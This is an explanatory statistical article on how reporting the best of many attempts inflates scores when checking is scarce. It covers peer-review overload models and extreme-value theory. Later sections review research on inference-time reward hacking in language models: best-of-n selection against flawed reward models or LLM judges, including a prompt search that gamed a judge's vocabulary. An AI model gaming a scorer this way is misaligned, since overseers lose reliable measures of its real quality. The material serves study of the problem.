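# How reporting the best of many attempts inflates results when checking is scarce

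## The problem: many attempts, one report, and too few checks

Best-of-K selection means making K attempts at something, scoring each, and reporting only the highest-scoring one. When the scores contain chance variation, the reported score tends to overstate how good the chosen attempt is, even if each score is honest and unbiased. Economists and decision analysts have studied versions of this problem for decades. It matters particularly in machine learning, because making another attempt often takes little effort, while carefully checking someone else's result can take a lot.

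Suppose a team wants to improve its language model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. The team writes 100 versions of the instructions that precede each question, but the wording makes no difference, so every version would average 70 per cent correct over many runs. Because the model picks its answers partly at random, the scores of single runs vary around 70 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The team runs each version once and reports the best score, which will on average be about 72.5. If someone runs the winning version again, the score will on average be 70, because the luck that put it on top does not carry over.

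Nobody here has lied. The team did get the score that it reports, and what the reader lacks is the other 99.

The benchmark score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, which in this case is a useful model. The team is the claimant, the party that makes the attempts and reports a result. The evaluator is whoever judges the report, such as a journal referee or a customer choosing between products. A rerun is an independent measurement of a result that somebody has already selected. The evaluator cannot tell from a reported score of 72.5 whether it came from one attempt with a better method or from the luckiest of 100 attempts with an ordinary one.

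### A higher average and a wider spread

Selection can do two things to a set of reports, and they have very different consequences. One is mean inflation, the distance between the expected best of K attempts and the expected single attempt. In the example it is 2.5 points. The other is gaming variance: the variance across reported results that comes from selecting among attempts and not from real differences in quality. If a thousand teams all went through the same empty exercise, their reports would not all read 72.5. Some would read 72 and a few would read 74, and the differences would mean nothing. (The word "gaming" suggests bad faith, but the variance is the same if the teams sincerely believe that they are looking for a better prompt.)

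Mean inflation does little harm to a ranking when it is the same for every team. Suppose a second team has a method that is one point better and also tries 100 empty variants. Its report will average 73.5, against the first team's 72.5. Both averages are 2.5 points too high, but the gap between them is right, which is enough for an evaluator who only wants to know which method is better. An evaluator who knows how many variants each team tried can also subtract the 2.5 points from each report.

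The evaluator can make no such correction for luck that differs from team to team, because the evaluator cannot tell who had it. Suppose the true gap is still one point, and each report has its own independent, bell-shaped error on top of the common shift. If the errors have a standard deviation of half a point, the worse team comes out ahead about 8 per cent of the time. That rises to 24 per cent with a standard deviation of one point and 41 per cent with three points, although the average report is the same in all three cases.

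Inflation preserves rankings when it raises every team's average result by the same amount, but unequal searching can reverse them. If the worse team tries 100 variants and the better team runs its method once, their reports will average 72.5 and 71 respectively, putting the worse team ahead. Unequal searching therefore turns mean inflation into variation between reports, and is itself a source of gaming variance. Claimants differ a good deal in money, computing power and patience, so an evaluator has no particular reason to assume that they searched equally hard.

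### Older versions of the idea

Most of the older literature concerns the upward shift. Thaler (1988) credits the first discussion of the "winner's curse" to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who wrote about auctions for drilling rights in 1971. *On Competitive Bidding* restates their hypothesis that the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize, and that a company's estimates for the tracts it wins will therefore tend to be too high even if its estimates are right on average. The paper then supports the hypothesis with a formal model.

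*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) applies the argument about auctions to a single decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. If three options are all worth zero and the estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision-maker should expect to be disappointed by that much. The expected disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the paper first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts it at 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart.

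Goodhart's law is broader. In *Problems of Monetary Management: The UK Experience*, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities use it for control. The law is usually shortened to say that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Picking the luckiest of many scores is one way this can happen, but people can also raise a score by changing what they do in ways that don't improve quality.

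The auction and decision models take the number of bidders or options as given. They don't explain why a claimant would make 100 attempts rather than five, or whether that number depends on how busy the evaluators are.

### A model of overloaded evaluators

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) proposes such a connection. This position paper, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), mainly argues that AI tools for peer review should check evidence rather than imitate human reviewers. It gives the example of a paper that reports a gain of half a percentage point on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. A tool that imitates reviewers would write a plausible paragraph about the paper's novelty, while a tool that checks evidence would rerun the experiment with different random seeds (the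 numbers that fix a program's chance choices) to see whether the gain remains.

In the model behind this argument, each claim has a true value, T, which the evaluator cannot see directly. A proper check reveals T. Without one, the evaluator relies on a proxy equal to T plus an error, Δ. You, Cao and Gurevych assume that Δ averages zero and is unrelated to T, so the error favours neither good nor bad work but makes them harder to tell apart.

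How much of the error gets through depends on three quantities. The claim rate, R, is the number of claims that arrive in a given period. The effective cost of a decisive check is the cost of one check divided by a measure of how conclusive its evidence is, so a ten-hour check that settles the matter only half the time has an effective cost of twenty hours. The checking capacity is the total effort that evaluators have available. Verification pressure, written Λ (the Greek capital lambda), is the work needed to check everything divided by the capacity to do it:

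Λ = R × (effective cost per check) ÷ (checking capacity)

The verification rate, q, is the share of claims that evaluators properly check. In the model, q is the smaller of 1 and 1/Λ, so evaluators can check every claim when Λ is 1 or less. Suppose a venue receives 1,000 claims a year, each claim takes an effective 40 hours to check, and 10,000 hours of expert time are available. Checking every claim would take 40,000 hours, so Λ is 4 and the evaluators can properly check a quarter of the claims. If submissions double and nothing else changes, Λ rises to 8 and q falls to one in eight.

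"Verification pressure" (Λ) refers to how overloaded evaluators are, although the name misleadingly suggests strict checking. When Λ is high, evaluators have far more claims than they can examine, so a claimant faces less scrutiny. Hiring more checkers lowers Λ. Demanding more thorough checks from the same number of people can raise it because each check takes longer, unless the evidence becomes so much more conclusive that it more than makes up for the extra time.

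Decisive checks are much harder to run in some fields than in others. According to You, Cao and Gurevych, testing a new wireless protocol at scale can take custom hardware and an expensive testbed, and real environments are noisy enough that the outcome may still be unclear. Researchers turn to simulators, which are cheap but may not match the conditions of actual use. Safety claims about self-driving cars often concern rare accidents, so even a long trial may do little to settle them. In experimental materials science, a single replication can require a long fabrication cycle and specialised equipment, so pressure can be high even with a moderate flow of claims.

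ICML received very roughly 25,000 submissions in one year, which gives some idea of the claim rate. This estimate comes from ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), which reports that the organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions, because reviewers linked to them had broken rules on the use of language models. The organisers worry about "thinly sliced contributions", large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme, and they think generative AI has increased the burden on reviewers.

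These figures are evidence about R, not about Λ as a whole. ICML draws some of its reviewers from the authors, so the supply of reviewers grows somewhat with the number of papers. But reading a paper is usually a much weaker check than the decisive one the model assumes, and a reviewer who never runs the code may be unable to notice a lucky score.

The formula for q also simplifies real reviewing. It assumes that reviewers check claims at random within a fixed budget. You, Cao and Gurevych acknowledge that committees direct their attention strategically. A committee that checks the most consequential or most suspicious claims could do better than its average verification rate suggests.

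### From overload to unreliable scores

In the main part of the paper the size of the proxy error is simply given. An appendix adds best-of-K selection in order to explain where some of the error might come from, and why it might grow as evaluators fall behind. The argument has four steps:

1. Overload raises the number of attempts. You, Cao and Gurevych reason that verification pressure makes competition sharper and that AI makes each further attempt cheaper, and they therefore treat K as something that rises, or at least does not fall, as Λ rises. This is an assumption of the model.
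2. More attempts raise the best result. This is plain probability: the chance that every one of K independent attempts stays below some given score shrinks as K grows, whenever a single attempt has any chance of beating that score.
3. If gains have a heavy tail, more attempts also raise the variance of the best result. A heavy tail here means that extreme values thin out more slowly than in an exponential distribution: most tweaks give almost nothing and a rare tweak gives a great deal. The condition is essential, since with bell-shaped noise the best of many attempts varies less from team to team than a single attempt does.
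4. Scores lose touch with true value. The added variance increases the noise-to-signal ratio, r, which is the variance of proxy error divided by the variance of true value across claims. As r rises, truth-coupling, ρ, the correlation between the scores that claims receive and their true value, goes down unless evaluators check everything.

The appendix also contains a version in which K grows exponentially with overload once Λ passes 1, so the typical best result does as well.

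Heavy tails are not unusual. Capen, one of the three oil engineers, told AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, that his group used a lognormal distribution in its analyses partly because they had observed it in the bidding. A lognormal has a heavy tail in the sense used here. But bids for oil leases are quite different from benchmark gains, so the shape of one distribution is little evidence of the shape of the other.

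The appendix subtracts the expected best result before it counts the error, so mean inflation drops out and only the scatter around the average best result adds to the noise. This fits the point about rankings, since a shift that all claimants share does not hide who is better. The argument therefore depends on the variance going up, and the easy demonstration that more attempts produce higher reports would not be enough.

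A further condition is that the selected gain does not reliably reappear in a rerun. With the 100 prompts, it never does, because the variants are identical in quality. In real searches, part of the gain is usually real. For example, a team that tries 100 learning rates (the setting that controls how far a model moves at each training step) will probably find one better than its first guess, and that part of the gain is an improvement in T. Counting the whole spread of best results as error would then overstate the damage.

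The appendix describes itself as "intentionally stylized" and explicitly does not claim that proxy gains in every field follow the heavy-tailed distribution it uses, or that attempts multiply exponentially under pressure. It makes the qualitative point that noise can grow quickly once the number of attempts responds to pressure and claimants report only the best. It offers no data on whether claimants make more attempts when evaluators are overloaded.

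## How far the best attempt overstates the truth

The claim that more attempts raise the best result rests on a short formula. Let F(x) be the probability that a single attempt scores at most x. The best of K attempts is at most x only when every one of them is, and if the attempts are independent these probabilities multiply:

P(best of K ≤ x) = F(x)^K

In the example of the 100 prompts, a single run has a 97.7 per cent chance of scoring 72 or less. The chance that all 100 runs do so is 0.977 to the power of 100, or about 10 per cent. About nine teams in ten will therefore have a score above 72 to report, although only one run in 44 scores that high. If each team had made ten runs, about one team in five would have had a score above 72.

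### How fast the best result grows

The formula works for any distribution, but how fast the best result grows with more attempts depends on how quickly larger values become rarer. The best of K attempts lies roughly near the score that one attempt in K exceeds. For exponential gains with an average of one, the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), so the best result is about ln K, the natural logarithm of K. For Pareto gains, the heavy-tailed family that You and colleagues use, the chance is x^(−3) if the exponent is 3 and the minimum gain is one. The best result then grows roughly as K^(1/3), so doubling it takes about eight times as many attempts. Large values become rare fastest for normal (bell-shaped) gains, and the best result grows only about as fast as the square root of ln K.

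The exponential case can be solved exactly without calculus. Suppose K light bulbs have exponential lifetimes that average one year. While all K are burning, the first failure takes 1/K of a year on average. These bulbs do not age, so the remaining K − 1 are as good as new, and the next failure takes another 1/(K − 1) of a year on average. The last bulb lasts another full year on average. The longest lifetime therefore averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, the K-th harmonic number.

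The expected best results are as follows.

| Attempts (K) | Normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | Exponential (mean 1) | Pareto (exponent 3, minimum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.93 | 2.95 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.19 | 6.29 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.49 | 13.54 |

Mean inflation is the difference between a row and the first row. The three distributions have different spreads, so the fairest unit is the standard deviation of a single attempt. At ten attempts, mean inflation is 1.5 standard deviations for normal gains, 1.9 for exponential and 1.7 for Pareto, so a claimant who tries ten variants gets about the same boost whatever the distribution. At 1,000 attempts the figures are 3.2, 6.5 and 13.9, so the heavy-tail assumption only begins to matter in large searches.

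You and colleagues derive the median of the best result and not its mean. For 100 Pareto attempts with exponent 3 the median is 5.25, a good deal less than the mean of 6.29, because a few claimants find something enormous and pull the average up. (Whether more attempts also make the reports more variable is a separate question, with a different answer for each distribution.)

### Attempts that share their luck

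Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the attempts are independent, and in a real search they seldom are. A team usually scores all its variants on the same questions, and two similar prompts will get many of the same questions right. If the questions happen to suit the model, all the scores rise together, which doesn't change which variant scores best.

de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, analyse this arrangement: K models, all equally good, answer the same n questions. If the results are normal, the winner's total score exceeds its true expectation by √n times the expected maximum of K correlated normal variables. Suppose that every pair of attempts has the same correlation, c. Each score then consists of a shared part with variance c and a private part with variance 1 − c, and only the private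 part helps in the selection. The inflation therefore shrinks by a factor of √(1 − c).

With a correlation of 0.5 between attempts, the expected best of 100 falls from 2.51 standard deviations to 1.77, about the same as for 16 independent attempts. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls to 0.79, which is less than three independent attempts would give. The number of variants a team tried can therefore be a poor guide to how much luck could have inflated its best result.

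A longer test reduces the inflation in the average score per question. The inflation in the total grows as √n, so the inflation in the average shrinks as 1/√n. In the example of the 100 prompts, a standard deviation of one point corresponds to a test of about 2,100 questions, if the model has an independent 70 per cent chance on each. Four times as many questions, or 8,400, would halve the inflation from 2.5 points to 1.25.

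De la Pena and colleagues show that the same square-root growth holds approximately for any results with finite variance, provided that there are enough questions for the number of variants. This makes the Pareto assumption somewhat harder to justify. A benchmark score is an average over many questions, and averages of many independent results are close to normal, so chance variation in the answers is unlikely to have a heavy tail. Heavy-tailed gains would need another source. The variants may really differ in quality, or a few may exploit a flaw in the benchmark, but in both cases the gain would reappear if someone reran the variant on the same benchmark. The source that best fits the appendix is luck that affects a whole run at once, such as a random seed that happens to make training go unusually well. That kind of luck doesn't average out over questions, and it disappears with a new seed.

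### When part of the gain is real

The results so far assume that every attempt is equally good. When attempts differ in quality, luck has less effect. De la Pena and colleagues prove that, on average, the winning score then exceeds the best attempt's true average by no more than it would if all the attempts were equally good. When one attempt is far better than the rest, chance rarely changes which one wins. Smith and Winkler's corrected figures for the optimizer's curse show the same thing.

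To find out how much of a winning score is real, assume that each attempt's score is a true part plus an error, that both are normal with an average of zero, and that they are independent. Write V for the variance of the true part across one claimant's attempts and W for the variance of the error. If V and W are equal, symmetry settles the matter: nothing distinguishes the two parts of the sum, so each accounts on average for half of any given score. In general,

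expected true part of an attempt with score s = s × V ÷ (V + W)

This holds because subtracting this fraction of the score from the true part leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with the score. For jointly normal variables, uncorrelated means independent, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score is. Selection doesn't change the fraction, because the attempts are independent and the others' lower scores add no information about the winner's true part once its own score is known.

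With 100 attempts and V and W both equal to one, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Only half of that, 1.77, is true value, so anyone who takes the reported 3.55 at face value will think the winner is twice as good as it is. The search was still worthwhile, since a single attempt would have had an expected true value of zero, but a search with a perfect measure would have found a variant worth 2.51.

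If the errors instead have three times the variance of the true part, the winning score rises to 5.02, but only a quarter of it is real, so the variant the team picks has a true value of 1.25. The noisier benchmark raises the reported score even though the team ends up with a worse variant.

You and colleagues prove the same result for citations in another appendix to their paper. In their Theorem F.4, a paper's citation score is its true value plus an error, which is multiplied by 1 − q because checking a share q of the claims removes part of it. The expected true value of a paper with score c is then ρ² × c, where ρ is the correlation between citation scores and true value. When true value and error are independent, ρ² is the share of the score's variance that comes from true value. A corollary extends this to the most cited of any number of independent papers. They illustrate it with two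 invented fields, whose numbers are not estimates for any actual discipline. In one, evaluators check a tenth of the claims and the error, before checking reduces it, has 100 times the variance of true value, so the top paper's expected true value is 1/82 of its score. In the other, evaluators check half the claims and the error starts with five times the variance of true value, so the fraction is 4/9.

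The fraction is also only an average. With equal variances, the winner's true value has a standard deviation of 0.71 around the expected 1.77, so some winners are much better than one would expect from their reported results, and others are worth nothing.

The appendix on best-of-K selection assumes that the selected gain does not reliably survive a rerun. This corresponds to V = 0 in the formula above, where all the variants have the same quality, which is the worst case for independent errors. The paper's two appendices therefore treat a selected score quite differently.

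### When errors have the heavier tail

In the normal case, large values of true quality and of error become rare in the same way. More attempts therefore raise both parts of the winning score in proportion, and the real share stays constant. If very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, the real share shrinks as attempts are added, and error increasingly determines which attempt wins.

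Suppose, for example, that the true quality of attempts is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The scorer measures it exactly, except that a bug adds ten points to a random 1% of attempts.

| Attempts (K) | Average reported score | Average true value of the winner | True value of the winner without the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.35 | 1.39 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 4.14 | 1.53 | 2.04 |
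| 100 | 7.43 | 1.09 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 11.50 | 1.50 | 3.24 |

With ten attempts, the bug usually doesn't occur, and the best attempt gets the highest score. With 100 attempts, it occurs at least once in 63 per cent of searches. If it occurs exactly once, the affected attempt wins whatever its quality, and its expected true value is zero. The reported score therefore keeps rising while the winner gets worse. At 1,000 attempts, about ten are affected and the best of those gets the highest score, so the winner's quality recovers somewhat. Unlike this bug, an error with a truly heavy tail has no maximum size, so a larger search can always turn up a larger error.

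El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the general question of how true value changes among the highest-scoring attempts as selection becomes stricter. Keeping the top 1 per cent is roughly comparable to taking the best of 100. Most of their theorems assume that the error is independent of true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption in two cases. The results depend heavily on the distributions of true value and error.

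| True value | Error | What happens as selection becomes stricter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent | True value rises, then levels off | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Normal | Normal, independent | True value keeps rising | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent | True value rises, then falls back to the average of all attempts | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
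| Power law | Power law, independent | Scores track true value if it has the clearly heavier tail; if the error does, their correlation turns negative | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Exponential, extending downwards from 0 | Power law, with a heavier tail for worse attempts | True value can fall without limit | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Normal | Normal, correlated with true value, smaller variance | True value keeps rising | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
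| Exponential | Heavy-tailed, larger for worse attempts | True value falls to zero, its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |

Exponential and power-law errors differ in how far attempts overshoot a high threshold once they pass it. A poor attempt needs a larger error to pass than a good one does. With exponential errors, every attempt that passes overshoots by the same amount on average, so scores above the threshold don't indicate quality. With power-law errors, the expected overshoot is proportional to the error the attempt needed, so poor attempts overshoot further and the very highest scores tend to be theirs. When the threshold is extremely high, good and poor attempts need almost the same enormous error, and selecting by score does no better than picking at random.

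The strictness of selection at which harm appears varies enormously. For a bounded true value with power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that harm can start when the selected fraction is about as small as the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the true value's. If scores and true value have a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is 14 per cent, or roughly the best of seven. But in one of their examples where both quantities follow power laws and the error has the heavier tail, the correlation turns negative only at about the best one in four million. Neither figure is a forecast for benchmarks, and knowing that a tail is heavy is not enough to tell whether a search of 100 variants has gone too far.

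The assumption of independence also matters, and it is doubtful in practice, since a trick that impresses a scorer may well cost some quality. In the correlated normal case, let C be the covariance between true value and error. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the real share of a very high score approaches

(V + C) ÷ (V + W + 2C)

When C = 0, the formula reduces to the fraction derived earlier. If the true part has variance two and the error has variance one, two thirds of the score is then real. If good attempts also tend to attract favourable errors, with C = 1, the share drops to three fifths. With C = −1 the share is one, because the scorer underrates good attempts so consistently that all of a high score is real. The share can be negative, but only if the error has a larger variance than the true part and a strong negative covariance with it. Selection then makes the expected outcome worse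 from the start, even without a heavy tail.

Dependence between error and true value can even reverse the effect of the error's tail. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed case, low true value goes together with large errors, and true value falls towards zero faster when the error's tail is lighter. So it isn't safe to rank situations by tail heaviness alone. The two papers also define "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "strong" when scores and true value become negatively correlated among the top attempts, while the 2025 paper uses the word only when true value sinks to its minimum. A bounded true value with independent power-law errors is therefore "strong" in the earlier paper and "weak" in the later one.

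### Letting a learned scorer choose

Experiments with language models can test some of this, because researchers can set the number of attempts and then judge the winner by another measure. In best-of-n sampling, which is best-of-K selection with n in place of K, a program collects n answers to the same question, a scorer rates each, and the program returns only the highest-rated one. The scorer is often a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

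In these experiments, unlike with the 100 prompts, scoring an answer again doesn't remove the error, because a reward model normally gives an answer the same score each time. Revealing its mistakes requires a different measure of quality.

An early example of a search that went too far comes from mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced 8,500 school-level word problems and trained a "verifier" to judge whether a proposed solution was correct. With a six-billion-parameter verifier, performance improved as the number of candidate solutions rose to 400, then declined. They attributed the decline to larger searches being more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. They mostly used 100 candidates, which captured most of the benefit, and found that a majority vote among the top three to five did better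 than taking the top one. Models have improved a great deal since 2021, so the figure of 400 is little guide to where a current scorer would fail.

Work at OpenAI from the GPT-3 period suggests that the turning point depends on the scorer and the task. An undated OpenAI post measures the strength of selection by the KL divergence, which is how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. For best-of-n, this distance is about ln n − 1 when n is large, so it grows slowly. In tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach a distance of about 10 with reinforcement learning before true performance began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to move that far. The mathematics verifier began to fail at 400 samples, a distance of only about 5.

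Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, ran two experiments. In the artificial one, they generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, and scored them with a reward model. They set "true" quality equal to the score, except among the top-scoring responses, where they made it fall as the score rose. As n increased, expected true quality first rose and then fell. When score and true quality diverged only in the top 5 per cent of responses, a softer rule that sometimes passes over the highest-rated response beat plain best-of-n by 10 per cent from about n = 50 onwards. So small a flaw matters because, by the F(x)^K formula, 50 responses have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one from the faulty top 5 per cent. Because the decline was built into the experiment, the result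 demonstrates the mechanism but cannot show how common it is.

Their other experiment is closer to practice. They trained reward models with 44 million parameters to imitate the preferences of an established reward model, which stood in for true quality. The training sets had between 10,000 and 80,000 pairs of answers, with either clean labels or 25 per cent of the labels corrupted. They repeated each training run with four random seeds. Each small model then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell. In others, the small model's scores conflicted with the larger model's throughout, and the best policy was not to select at all. This is better evidence because nobody put the errors in by hand at the top of the scale. But the reward models were tiny, and "true quality" was itself the output of a learned scorer, which may have flaws.

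The paper's abstract describes the pattern of rise and decline as inevitable, but its main theorem is weaker. The theorem is that expected true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once, which also allows steady improvement, steady decline, and a fall followed by a rise. Even this looks too strong as stated, because the scorer with the ten-point bug makes true quality rise, fall and rise again. The theorem requires quality to be bounded, but cutting off the bell curve at five standard deviations meets that requirement and leaves the figures practically unchanged. The conclusion does hold if we also assume that true quality itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases.

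Recent work has concentrated on when the decline occurs. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions with right and wrong answers, and compares the upper tails of the scores that correct and incorrect answers receive. A scorer can rate correct answers higher on average and still give most of the highest scores to incorrect ones. Suppose that both kinds of answer are equally common and their scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for incorrect ones. About one answer in 83 scores above 4, and 94 per cent of those are wrong. The paper derives four patterns of behaviour from this comparison and reports that its experiments confirm the classification. It also offers a warning sign that needs only the scores, but cautions that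 the related stopping rule suits cases where the scores of right and wrong answers separate clearly.

*Tail Competition* doesn't explain why the scores of wrong answers should be so widely spread. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) offers an explanation from earlier research. In a small sample, most answers resemble those the reward model was trained on, and its ratings are useful. A very large sample also contains unusual answers that the training data hardly covered, and the model may reward these for features that only happened to accompany quality in that data. On this account, the errors depend on the kind of answer, a case that the theorems assuming independent errors don't cover.

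Best-of-n can still be a good method. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge it by win-rate, the share of comparisons in which the selected answer beats an ordinary one. They assume that the scorer usually agrees with true preferences about pairs of typical answers, and prove that best-of-n is then optimal if n is well chosen. If n is too large, it can still perform poorly, because agreement on typical answers does little to guarantee agreement on the highest-scoring ones. They also propose a variant whose guaranteed performance does not decline as n grows. These results are theoretical, and choosing n well requires some knowledge of true quality.

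A scoring error does harm when it favours some answers over others. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a scorer that adds the same constant to every answer gets every score wrong but still picks the right winner. Wahi also describes a production system in which an automated search revised the prompt and a language model judged the results. One revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of outputs whose reasoning passed the judge from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. This is a single case, and the search revised prompts instead of choosing among finished answers. But the gain came from a stable preference of the judge, so retesting the same prompt with the same judge would presumably have confirmed it.

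## When more attempts make reported results more or less variable

If a thousand teams each ran one of the 100 worthless prompts once, their reported scores would have a standard deviation of one point. If every team ran all 100 and reported the best score, the standard deviation would be only 0.43 points. The average report would be 2.5 points too high, but the smaller spread would make it easier to rank the teams. A team whose method is one point worse than another's would report the higher score about 5 per cent of the time if both reported the best of 100, compared with 24 per cent if both made a single run.

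The appendix by You and colleagues relies on the opposite effect, in which variance grows with the number of attempts. When all claimants make the same number of independent attempts, whether the variance of the best result grows or shrinks with more attempts depends on the shape of the distribution of gains. The table shows this variance for five shapes.

| Attempts (K) | Uniform (0 to 1) | Normal (standard deviation 1) | Exponential (mean 1) | Lognormal (σ = 1) | Pareto (exponent 3, minimum 1) |
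|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.67 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.0069 | 0.34 | 1.55 | 18.2 | 3.87 |
| 100 | 0.000096 | 0.18 | 1.63 | 54.0 | 18.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000010 | 0.12 | 1.64 | 139 | 84.5 |

The columns start from different values, so the changes down each column matter more than comparisons across them. As the number of attempts rises from one to 1,000, the variance of the best gain falls to an eighth of its starting value when gains are normally distributed, but rises more than a hundredfold when they follow the Pareto distribution.

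### Where the numbers come from

Uniform gains have a ceiling at one. The best of K attempts averages K/(K + 1), and its variance is

K ÷ ((K + 1)² × (K + 2))

which is close to 1/K² when K is large. With 1,000 attempts the average report is about a thousandth below the ceiling, so there is hardly any room left for reports to differ.

For exponential gains, the light bulbs used earlier to find the average also give the variance. An exponential waiting time has a variance equal to the square of its average, so the wait for the next failure while i bulbs are burning has variance 1/i². The waits are independent, and the variance of the longest lifetime is therefore

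1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/K²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, and the wait for the last bulb alone contributes 1. Starting with more bulbs only adds short waits at the beginning, which increase the total time without making it much less predictable. Boucheron and Thomas (2012), in *Concentration inequalities for order statistics*, use the same decomposition, called Rényi's representation, to derive bounds on the maxima of other distributions.

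The logarithm of a Pareto gain with a minimum of one has an exponential distribution, so on a logarithmic scale the spread of the best result levels off as it does for the bulbs. A constant spread in logarithms means a constant percentage spread in the gain itself. For an exponent of 3, the standard deviation of the best result settles at about 68 per cent of its average. The average keeps growing with more attempts, so the standard deviation does too.

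The bulbs give exact values as well. If G is the best of K gains and α is the exponent, then

average of G = product of i ÷ (i − 1/α), for i from 1 to K

average of G² = product of i ÷ (i − 2/α), for i from 1 to K

and the variance is the average of G² minus the square of the average of G. With one attempt and α = 3, this is 3 − 1.5² = 0.75. For many attempts it approaches 0.845 × K^(2/3), and for any α above 2 it grows as K^(2/α). Ten times as many attempts therefore multiply the variance by about 4.6 if α is 3, but only by 1.6 if α is 10.

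When gains are normally distributed, the variance has no formula this simple. For large K it is roughly π² ÷ (12 ln K), which gives 0.119 for 1,000 attempts against a true value of 0.124. The variance falls so slowly that a claimant would have to square the number of attempts to halve it. Boucheron and Thomas remark that a standard inequality for functions of normal variables shows only that the variance is at most one for any K, which doesn't establish that it declines.

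### The hazard rate near the best result

A rule from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, explains all five columns. It uses the hazard rate h(x), the density at x divided by the probability of exceeding x. An attempt that reaches x goes beyond it by roughly 1/h(x) on average. Exponential gains with a mean of one have a hazard rate of one everywhere, so an attempt that reaches x goes one unit beyond it on average, whatever x is.

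The best result lies near the value that one attempt in K exceeds, here called x_K, with a scatter that depends on how far attempts overshoot at that height. For large K,

variance of the best of K ≈ constant ÷ h(x_K)²

If the hazard rate is higher at x_K than at lower values, attempts that reach x_K rarely exceed it by much, so different claimants' best results are close together. If the hazard rate is lower there, the few attempts that reach x_K can far exceed it, and the best results vary widely between claimants.

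Boucheron and Thomas derive the constant from standard limit theorems. It is π²/6 for normal, exponential and lognormal gains. For Pareto gains with exponent 3 it is about 7.6, because the hazard rate keeps falling above x_K, which allows larger overshoots. At K = 1,000, x_K is 10 and the hazard rate is 3/10, so the variance is about 7.6 × 11.1, or 84.5, as in the table. For 1,000 normal attempts, the hazard rate at x_K is 3.37 and the rule gives a variance of 0.145. The true variance is 0.124, so the rule gets the direction of change right but is still rather inaccurate at 1,000 attempts.

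Some results don't require K to be large. Boucheron and Thomas show that if the hazard rate h never falls, the variance of the best of two or more attempts is at most twice the average of 1/h² at the second-best attempt. *Tail index estimation, concentration and adaptivity* (2015) gives a similar bound for distributions without this property, with a factor of four instead of two. These upper bounds can show that the variance stays small, but not that it grows.

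Khaledi and Kochar (2000), in *On dispersive ordering between order statistics in one-sample and two-sample problems*, show that if the hazard rate falls throughout, every additional attempt makes the best result at least as dispersed as before. This means that the gap between any two percentiles, such as the 10th and the 90th, cannot shrink, so the variance cannot shrink either. Pareto gains with exponent 3 have a hazard rate of 3/x, which falls throughout, so the spread of their best result in the table starts growing with the second attempt.

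Almost all of this scatter comes from the highest attempt. Khaledi and Kochar's review chapter, *Stochastic Orderings among Order Statistics and Sample Spacings*, cites a 1982 theorem by David and Groeneveld that higher-ranked attempts in a set have higher variance when the hazard rate is falling. For 100 Pareto attempts with exponent 3, the best has a variance of 18.2 and the second best only 1.7.

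### Lognormal gains

The lognormal distribution, which Capen's group saw in bids for oil leases, has a heavy tail, but its hazard rate first rises and then falls. The turning point depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm.

With σ = 1, about two thirds of all attempts lie beyond the turning point, and the variance of the best result grows from the start, as in the table, but more slowly than for the Pareto gains. For large K, the variance of the best lognormal gain grows faster than any power of ln K but more slowly than any power of K.

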